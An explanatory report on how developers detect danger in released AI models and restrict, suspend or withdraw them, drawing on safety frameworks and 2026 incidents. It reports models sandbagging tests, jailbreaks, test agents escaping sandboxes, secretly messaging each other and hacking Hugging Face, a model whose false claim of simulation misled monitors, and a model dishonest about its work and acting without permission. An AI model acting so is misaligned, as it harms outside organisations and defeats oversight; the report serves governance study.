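# Withdrawing or Restricting AI Models After Release

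## What withdrawing a released AI model means

Withdrawing an AI model means taking it out of use after its developer has released it. This report covers general-purpose models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer may want to withdraw a model that proves more dangerous in use than it seemed at release. Switching the model off is the drastic response, but the developer can also take milder measures.

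Developers retire many AI models for reasons unrelated to danger, usually commercial ones. They announce a date on which the old model will stop working, and customers move to a newer one. The industry calls this deprecation. Unscheduled removals are easiest soon after release. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products could depend on either.

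### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies give these documents their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers they commonly cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California law now requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,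 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. They include monitoring use, checking who holds an account and training models to refuse harmful requests. Developers also run classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to adopt a particular safeguard if a model crosses a particular threshold.

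The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the standard example, a model that could coach a malicious person with no relevant training through making and releasing a pathogen, much as a human expert might. The threshold is the point at which that person would have a substantial chance of succeeding with a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model reaches it, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. The storage condition exists because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse, so even perfect refusals would give no protection if the weights were stolen.

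It is hard to establish whether a model has crossed such a line. A decisive experiment would have novices build and release real weapons, so developers test for easier things, such as whether the model can answer difficult biology questions. A poor score is reassuring, but a good score doesn't settle the question, so some developers leave a margin and act when a model comes near the threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers strengthened safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed it. Evidence discovered after release is likely to be just as unclear.

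Thresholds also need a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models and tools, and developers differ on which of these they count. OpenAI's biological threshold, in the text that METR collected, uses a fixed baseline, comparing the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Several other companies compare their models with their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, since each new release raises the level of risk that the next developer may treat as normal.

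Most of these commitments concern the decision to release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, as quoted in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight contain conditions for halting its development. The wording mostly describes models that have not yet been released, though a promise not to deploy could be read as a promise to stop deploying. Only one of the passages METR gathered on halting deployment spells out taking down a model already in service, and it comes from a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Such a clause is a fallback provision, which states what happens if a released model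 crosses a threshold and the required safeguards are not in place.

### When a model crosses a threshold after release

Delay is the safe default before a launch, because a model that nobody can reach does little harm. After a launch, the model stays available until someone acts, and by then people have built things on it. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to break customers' applications and push some customers to competitors, and they think it could lead to deaths in certain industries. They also expect dependence on a model to grow as more people adopt it and use it for more sensitive tasks. If a test result that would have delayed a launch by a few weeks arrives once the model is in service, the developer must therefore choose between the harm of leaving the model available and the harm of withdrawing it.

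A developer can arrive in this position by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

**Testers missed a capability the model already had.** Testers find out what a model can do through elicitation, which means trying to draw out its best performance by prompting, tools or further training. If they put less effort into this than later users do, they will underestimate the model. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested, and that some models have underperformed on evaluations in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. Other dangers don't arise in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues mention harmful interactions with other systems and effects that take a long time to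 develop.

**Someone added the capability later.** Users and developers keep improving a model after release. They train it further on specialised data, connect it to a web browser or other tools, let it spend more computing power on each answer, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. None of these changes requires a new model, and some can look harmless. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Home-made agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run without interruption. Start-ups sell them to the public, and journalists later discover that political groups have used them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The model's weights haven't changed since release, but even a thorough test before launch would have examined a different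 product from the one now in use.

**The safeguards failed.** In this case, the developer knew of the capability but released the model anyway, expecting its safeguards to prevent misuse. Attackers usually get past safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats them. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Jailbreaks can be as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense, which researchers have used to get past refusal training. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attack success rates reported by developers fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained fairly high for an attacker with ten tries.

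A single successful attack does not necessarily mean that a model has crossed a threshold. In the biological example, the threshold depended on whether a determined user would *reliably* fail. One stray answer is not enough to decide that, though a universal jailbreak in wide circulation almost is. A model can also cross a threshold without the developer being the cause. Stelling and colleagues observe that new methods of attack can make safeguards inadequate while the model's capabilities stay the same. Theft of the weights would be the most complete failure, because a thief could remove the refusals and run the model without any classifier. No such theft had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025.

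The three routes call for different remedies because they leave the developer with different options. If a new feature added the danger, the developer can often remove it. A broken safeguard may need only a patch, after which the original case for release still holds. A missed capability is worse because the decision to release rested on a wrong measurement, and strong enough safeguards may never have existed for that model.

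An incident can involve both a missed capability and a failed safeguard. For example, testers might mistake a model's refusals to answer dangerous questions for a lack of ability, and a jailbreak discovered months later would then reveal both problems. To avoid this mistake, which METR describes, several developers test versions of their models with the refusals removed.

### Three forms of release

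What a developer can do next depends on where the weights are.

Consumers reach an AI model through an app or website, while businesses can use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. In both cases the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers the developer controls and users never hold a copy. The developer can alter it or switch it off for everyone at once, without anybody's cooperation, but often cannot see everyone affected. When a business builds a product on the API, its customers are second-order users, and O'Brien and colleagues note that these users are harder to identify than people who pay the developer directly.

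Enterprise customers such as banks and hospitals may buy access to a model under a negotiated contract, often through a cloud provider that runs it in its own data centres. The model is still hosted, so the customer has no copy, but the cloud provider may have one. To stop the model, the developer may then need the provider to act, or need a technical control it kept when it handed over the weights. The provider may also run different safeguards around the model, so a fix that works on the developer's servers may not work on the provider's. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to take particular care where partners have access to weights, and to write the right to restrict or shut down a model into their contracts before they need it.

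Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's R1. Nobody can stop every copy of such a model from running. Sites that host the files, such as Hugging Face, can remove them, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies that others have stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because, they say, the restrictions they discuss are largely unenforceable for such models.

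A developer can offer one model in several of these forms, and the most open one limits what a withdrawal can achieve. For example, switching off the API does little to reduce the danger from a model if people can also download it.

### Four steps in order of severity

O'Brien and colleagues list the measures available for a hosted model, which they call "deployment corrections". The table orders these measures, along with ordinary safeguard repairs, by how much of the service remains.

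| Step | What users lose | Examples | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair safeguards | Harmful answers, and some harmless ones that resemble them | Patching a jailbreak; adding a stricter classifier; further refusal training | The developer loosens the safeguard |
| Restrict | Access for some users, or some uses, features or volume | Blocking suspect accounts; serving only approved customers; capping prompts per hour; ending fine-tuning or web browsing | The developer lifts the limit |
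| Suspend or withdraw | The whole model | Removing it from the market; cutting power to the servers that run it | A suspension ends when service resumes; a withdrawal is for good, though the weights may survive |
| Delete weights | Any prospect of its return | Erasing every copy the developer and its partners hold | None, short of training the model again |

The differences between these categories are a matter of degree. O'Brien and colleagues classify output filtering as a restriction on capability, while the table lists it as repair because it targets harmful answers and everyone keeps the model. For a virologist, though, a filter that blocked most questions about virology would effectively be a restriction. Suspension and withdrawal look the same to a customer on the first day. They differ in what the developer intends, and the developer may not have decided yet. Anthropic's Claude Fable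 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes these measures as a spectrum whose parts a developer can combine. In the hypothetical case of the hourly prompt limit, the company reimposes the limit for most customers but exempts emergency services and others whose work is critical to safety.

Switching a model off stops people from misusing it through the developer's service, but a thief could still take the weights. Deleting the weights addresses that risk. Under its superseded policy, Anthropic would replace a model with a weaker one if it could not prevent misuse, and delete the weights if it could not protect them from theft. Deletion is the most severe step, but for an open-weight model it is also one of the least useful, because every downloaded copy remains intact.

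## How a danger comes to light after release

A developer cannot take any of these steps until somebody notices that the model is more dangerous than it seemed. Testing before release should make such discoveries rare, but it misses some dangers, and models keep gaining abilities after it ends.

### What tests before release miss

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, tried to guard against weak elicitation by requiring staff to work with the resources of a realistic attacker. They had to test versions of the model without its refusal training and consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). They also had to estimate informally how much better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests. Anthropic had previously set a sixfold buffer between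 its models and the threshold. It dropped that figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears only late in a long run. Four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests came to light in the summer of 2026, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tester who allowed an hour per task might well have seen nothing wrong. Outside testers may not get to examine the finished product at all. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

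Models that suspect a test may behave better than they would in real use. Models can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic had told Claude in its test prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, reached the real internet and kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statements about being in a test are therefore a poor guide to what it will do outside one. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

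### How a released model gains ability

Even a perfect test would go out of date as people add tools and scaffolding to a released model. A better prompt can get the model to work through a problem in stages instead of guessing. Users can also use more computation by generating many answers and keeping the best. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each try, twenty independent tries will produce at least one correct solution about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), which helps if the user can recognise it. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning alters them but starts from the released model and costs little.

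In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power spent on training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey drew on published results rather than new experiments, and different techniques helped with different tasks. Developers now build many of these methods into their models before release, so the figures don't show how much improvement is still available in 2026.

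More recent evidence, about behaviour more than ability, comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an account of how its models broke out of a test in July 2026. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the computers around it during hacking tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's own software and instructions. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it may not hold for businesses that use the API, which often write their own software and instructions.

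The same incident also showed what extra computation and cooperation can add to a model's abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents, which are copies of a model working on their own through a long task, were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave one another messages. They shared discoveries and continued each other's work, and the agents that spent the most computation on reasoning drove most of the activity. OpenAI concluded that the agents could do far more together than any one could alone, which a test of a single agent would not have measured.

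### Scheduled re-testing

The obvious way to catch such gains is to test released models again. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model, new or existing, became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met this standard if its effective compute rose fourfold on automated tests in dangerous subjects, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold rise means the model performs as well as the old one would with four times the training compute. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. The executive in charge of the policy could also order an assessment earlier.

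The assessment would ideally take about a month, after which the chief executive and that officer decided what to do. An improvement that arrived just after one assessment could therefore wait about seven months for a decision without anyone breaking the rule. A single new technique in that time could exceed the fourfold rise that counted as notable, as the typical technique did in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. The automated tests would detect the improvement only if somebody reran them with the new technique. Anthropic left some headroom for progress by requiring its staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible techniques. A surprising advance could still go unnoticed, as could methods that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, which the policy did not count as widely accessible.

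Testing more often can make evaluations less thorough. Anthropic found this happening with its original three-month testing interval, so it lengthened the interval in 2024.

Anthropic abandoned the rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, including their test results and safeguards. The reporting interval can be shorter than the old testing interval, and outsiders can check whether a report has appeared. However, the policy sets no deadline for retesting an old model. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Neither condition covers a released model that other people have made more capable.

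### Other channels of discovery

Between tests, a developer learns most from its own traffic. Its staff and automated monitors can see the requests that users send to a hosted model and can trace a pattern of misuse to particular accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, whose operators had tricked Claude with extended role-playing, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Monitoring detects a danger only once someone is exploiting it, and a developer can't monitor copies of an open-weight model running outside its own systems.

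An automated alert can reach an engineer within minutes if the monitor is running and detects the problem. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning its models write before they act, but it was not using them on the tests that went wrong in July. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model wrote that everything around it was simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

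Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's programme seeks universal jailbreaks, so it reveals broken safeguards more often than unknown capabilities. Reports go directly to the company, which can fix the problem, but nobody who finds a jailbreak is obliged to submit it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to fix flaws quickly enough that an attacker would gain little, but set no specific deadline. One of its goals for 2026 is to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty hunters combined, which suggests that outsiders were still finding jailbreaks that staff had missed.

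Independent researchers can test any model they can get an account for, and may then report what they find to the developer, the public or a government. A report by Amazon researchers, for example, figured in the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Finding out why a model misbehaved requires much more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Such investigations are slow. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the OpenAI incident five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it, and METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks.

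Government testers often work with safeguards reduced, so they can see abilities that ordinary users cannot easily reach. In a test that began on 25 July 2026, AISI recorded 19 attempts by models to act against outside systems, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says that AISI told it on 3 August, and that tests with lowered safeguards measure what a model can do, not how it ordinarily behaves in public use. Transformer points out that a company has no obligation to listen to such testers. Legal duties to report incidents fall on developers, who must report to governments.

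The last way a danger comes to light is through an incident, which the victim may notice first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face discovered an AI agent had broken into its systems and announced this on 16 July, but did not know which model was responsible. A victim that cannot identify the model cannot ask the right developer to act.

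### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to escape an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had behaved similarly. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1, released a month earlier.

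The developers' own accounts show how long some of this activity went unrecognised.

| Activity | First occurred or first seen | Recognised by people who could act | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents using forbidden channels and the internet | Late May, when one team noticed signs of it | 19 July, after a security alert | About eight weeks |
| OpenAI agents running commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | Nine days |
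| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |

At OpenAI, some staff had seen part of the problem, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. At Anthropic, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had examined closely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The company's search of 141,006 test runs missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

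Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported restricting any released model as a result. OpenAI isolated the weights of the unreleased research model that had driven the break-in, and paused some training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, had played a smaller part and stayed in service. Paying ChatGPT users received an updated version on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The July version stayed in the coding product Codex and in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and the riskier parts of training for unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also set new rules for testing partners, but exempted customers of models with safeguards, such as Fable 5. It planned similar rules for partners using Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards, and this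 plan was the closest it came to a restriction. Meta said in August that it was still investigating.

Both companies left their released models alone because the tests had run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic later checked and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. That is a fair reason not to restrict ordinary customers, although the company ran the check itself and with hindsight. It does not apply to partners who use Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

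Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. It took an accident and weeks of investigation to produce this evidence about a model already in use.

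### The standard of proof

The evidence is often incomplete, so a developer needs a rule for cases of doubt. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic expected that this might mean adding safeguards to models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

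The 2026 policy's standards of proof are less uniform. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met "if we determine" that models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that automation has probably caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. For sabotage by AI systems, a plausible danger is enough. Proof matters less for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing stronger safeguards.

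The right standard of evidence depends on how much harm acting would cause. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* the harm that acting would prevent if it has, and *C* the harm that acting would cause. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a probability just above 0.1% is enough. If *L* is only twice *C*, the probability must exceed 50%. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely for a catastrophe, but the comparison shows why different steps need different standards. Weak evidence can justify a stricter classifier because users would lose only some harmless answers. Switching off a model that hospitals depend on calls for much stronger evidence because patients could die.

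After July, OpenAI adopted a rule for responding to the most severe alerts its monitors raise about a model's actions. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing an internal run delays research but doesn't interrupt service to customers.

A developer that takes precautions only after a model is proven dangerous has less reason to look for proof, since a test it never runs cannot show that the model has crossed a threshold. Requiring the developer to rule out the danger gives it a reason to test. Failing tests of dangerous capabilities can help clear a model, but better models fail fewer of these tests. Eventually no one can rule out the danger for any leading model, and developers must then take the same precautions for all of them, however much they differ in risk.

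Because *C* rises once customers depend on a model, a developer can reasonably keep it in service even if the same evidence would have stopped its release. The developer then has more reason to use less disruptive measures while the investigation continues.

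## The range of responses and how one is chosen

A developer can restrict a model without shutting it down by limiting who uses it, how much they use it, what it can do or what they use it for. O'Brien and colleagues group their deployment corrections into these four kinds of restriction and a fifth category, shutdown.

### What each kind of correction leaves open

The quickest way to limit users is to block an account suspected of misuse. Few other users notice, but the blocked user may return under another name. The developer can also serve only approved customers, who are placed on an allowlist. This keeps out attackers the developer cannot identify, as long as the approved accounts are secure. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past another company's filters. That company considers keeping its model available to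 approved customers, but withdraws it from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, end users or applications built on the model. They help against harms that need volume, such as mass-produced misinformation, but do little when a single answer is enough to cause harm, such as a workable design for a pathogen.

Limits on capabilities or features can be more precise. The developer can filter answers, stop offering fine-tuning, prevent the model from setting its own sub-goals, or shorten its context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once. Some of these changes break products. For example, an application that sends long prompts will fail if the window shrinks. Training the model to refuse certain requests breaks fewer products, but the model keeps the underlying ability, and a new jailbreak could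 give users access to it.

The developer can also forbid certain uses, such as running self-driving cars. It can enforce a ban only if it knows who its customers are and what they are building. An early ban also makes a later shutdown less harmful, because fewer critical services will depend on the model.

A shutdown can include a ban on bringing the model back until independent reviewers approve. The developer must still decide what to offer instead. The obvious substitute is an older version, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists returning to a "known-safe" version among a provider's options. However, an older version may have the same fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw it too.

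### Preparing a response

O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. Preparation largely determines how quickly the other stages can be carried out.

To prepare, staff work out how a catastrophe could happen, choose the evidence that would trigger action and agree on a first step. For biological weapons, one trigger might be proof that someone had used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen. Another might be proof that someone had designed a harmless organism with the same abilities, which could give warning before a weapon existed. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. Staff train with a written plan that lists the response team and its tasks.

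Later proposals mostly add detail to this stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that companies write response plans, test how staff escalate a problem and get to know outside experts in advance. It warns that a legal duty to report incidents does not give anyone the capacity to respond to them. *AI Security Priorities* ranks work on such plans third for cost-effectiveness. It proposes that a business using a model disable the affected application, while the provider revokes access or retrains the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice has developers estimate when they might build a model beyond their highest risk tier, so that authorities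 can also plan.

A December 2024 article in Tech Policy Press found no detailed plan for incidents after release in the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Under a later xAI policy, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company "may" shut a system down completely until it has a more targeted response. Shutting down first and narrowing the response later makes sense when an incident is moving fast and nobody knows the cause, but Stelling and colleagues point out that words like "may" weaken the commitment.

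### Who may decide, and how fast

A plan is of little use unless someone has both the authority and the technical means to carry it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped it, the obstacle was usually legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

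O'Brien and colleagues let each developer choose who has the authority to act, but they describe the options. Some decisions have to be automatic because a person would be too slow. For example, a filter must block instructions for making a pathogen before they reach the user. Developers can authorize many employees to make other decisions on their own. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to pause work, and Amazon lets customer-support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. The plan should also specify who decides when senior managers can't be reached.

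Another of their hypothetical cases combines these arrangements. Between 1 and 2 a.m., a newly released model gives irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. Once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m. the night staff have concluded that someone is hijacking customers' requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The hijacker turns out to be a copy of the model that was taking computing power from other copies to finish a task.

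The automatic limit in this case is less sensitive than it looks. Only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who can mark it. Even if all of those people complain, complaints reach the limit of 3% of all answers only when 30% of answers are bad. A lower limit would act sooner but would also cut customers off more often because of ordinary faults. Staff also learn to ignore alerts when false alarms are frequent. This is another reason O'Brien and colleagues set a higher bar for shutdown than for mild measures.

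In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) instead bases the choice between automatic and human decisions on whether the AI is working against its operators. If systems have run out of control by accident, automatic circuit-breakers should stop them and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, people should authorise increasingly severe measures, because it will adapt to each one. The proposal addresses catastrophes in which officials might have to shut down networks or power supplies, but the distinction also applies to a single model. In the night-time case, the automatic limit left essential customers connected, so the hijacker kept access until a person stepped in.

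### Acting and restoring service

When carrying out a response, the developer first contains the incident and then removes its cause. If a user is designing a pathogen, closing the account may contain the problem at once. Changing the model so that it no longer helps takes longer, because staff must check that the change works and causes no new faults. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but changing the model still matters because other people may try the same thing.

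Responders who act quickly can lose information. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed temporarily to learn who it is and what it wants. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal published for criticism, devotes the first six hours to preserving evidence before anyone settles on an explanation.

Recovery includes deciding whether the model should return at all. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers checking the repair. They also advise developers to write exceptions into their uptime guarantees so that they aren't under contractual pressure to restart too early. Gruetzemacher adds that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the original danger. There is little legal guidance on these decisions.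 Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained when a system may resume.

### A worked decision

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a flaw in a released model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $1 million a day. A restriction would remove 80% of that loss and cost $0.3 million a day in lost service. Suspending the model would remove all of it and cost $3 million a day.

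| Option | Daily cost of the measure | Expected daily loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Restrict | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Suspend | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |

Restriction is the cheapest option. Suspension becomes cheaper only when $0.3 million plus the 20% of expected loss that remains under restriction exceeds $3 million. The full expected loss must then exceed $2.7 million ÷ 0.2, or $13.5 million a day. Dividing this by $10 billion gives a daily chance of disaster of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. If that chance persisted for a year, the probability of at least one disaster would be about 39%.

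The choice of response depends on which options the developer compares, as well as on the numbers. Suspension is better than doing nothing once the daily chance exceeds 1 in 3,333, but a restriction is better still until the chance reaches 1 in 740. A developer that considered only suspension and doing nothing would miss the better option in that range and switch the model off.

The calculation leaves out many factors. Nobody knows the daily chance of an event that has never happened, and the 80% is also a guess. If the restriction removed only half of the expected loss, suspension would become the better choice at a daily chance of about 1 in 1,850. A developer unsure of these figures can check whether other plausible values would change the choice.

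An average also equates a small chance of an irreversible disaster with a modest daily cost. Because a developer can end an unnecessary suspension but can't undo a pandemic, it has reason to suspend somewhat earlier than the average alone would justify, especially if an investigation will soon settle the matter. With these figures, three days of suspension would cost $7.5 million more than three days of restriction, counting the expected loss that remains. That might be an acceptable price for time to find out whether the restriction works.

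The totals also combine costs that fall on different people. Suppose the developer would pay only 5% of the damage from a disaster but the whole cost of a restriction. Restricting the model would then save the developer money only if the daily chance of a disaster exceeded about 1 in 1,300, whereas society would benefit from about 1 in 27,000. The developer could also restrict the model too readily, if the $3 million includes its own lost revenue but not its customers' losses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool the cost of withdrawing a model, much as shipowners share losses through mutual insurance, which would reduce the penalty for acting first.

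### The harm a shutdown can do

The harm caused by a sudden suspension depends on what people were using the model for. A hospital that relied on it to summarise records or prioritise patients would have to hand the work back to its staff immediately. The danger to patients would depend on whether enough staff were on duty and still able to do the job without the model.

The timing of a software shutdown matters because an agent cut off while moving a customer's database could leave the records split between two systems. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, though even that can injure riders, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. With AI agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Operators can limit the damage by first refusing new tasks and letting those already under way reach a safe point, unless the tasks themselves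 are the danger.

If security teams lose a model that finds flaws in their software, attackers can still exploit the flaws they have already found. The customers for Claude Mythos 5, for example, were a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and they lost access when Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly recommend arranging fallbacks in advance. A safety-critical customer might keep access through an allowlist, return to an earlier model, switch to ordinary software or rely on human operators. The developer should contact these customers first when it restricts or withdraws a model. A contract can require a customer to keep a backup but can't ensure that the backup works. O'Brien and colleagues think that in some settings, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting AI use from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

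Good fallbacks also make it easier to act on weaker evidence. If they halved the cost of suspension in the worked example to $1.5 million a day, suspension would become the best option at a daily chance of about 1 in 1,670 instead of 1 in 740. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about national infrastructure, that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the resulting harm will be manageable.

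### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Cancelling a release avoids most of these drawbacks. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Without permission, it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

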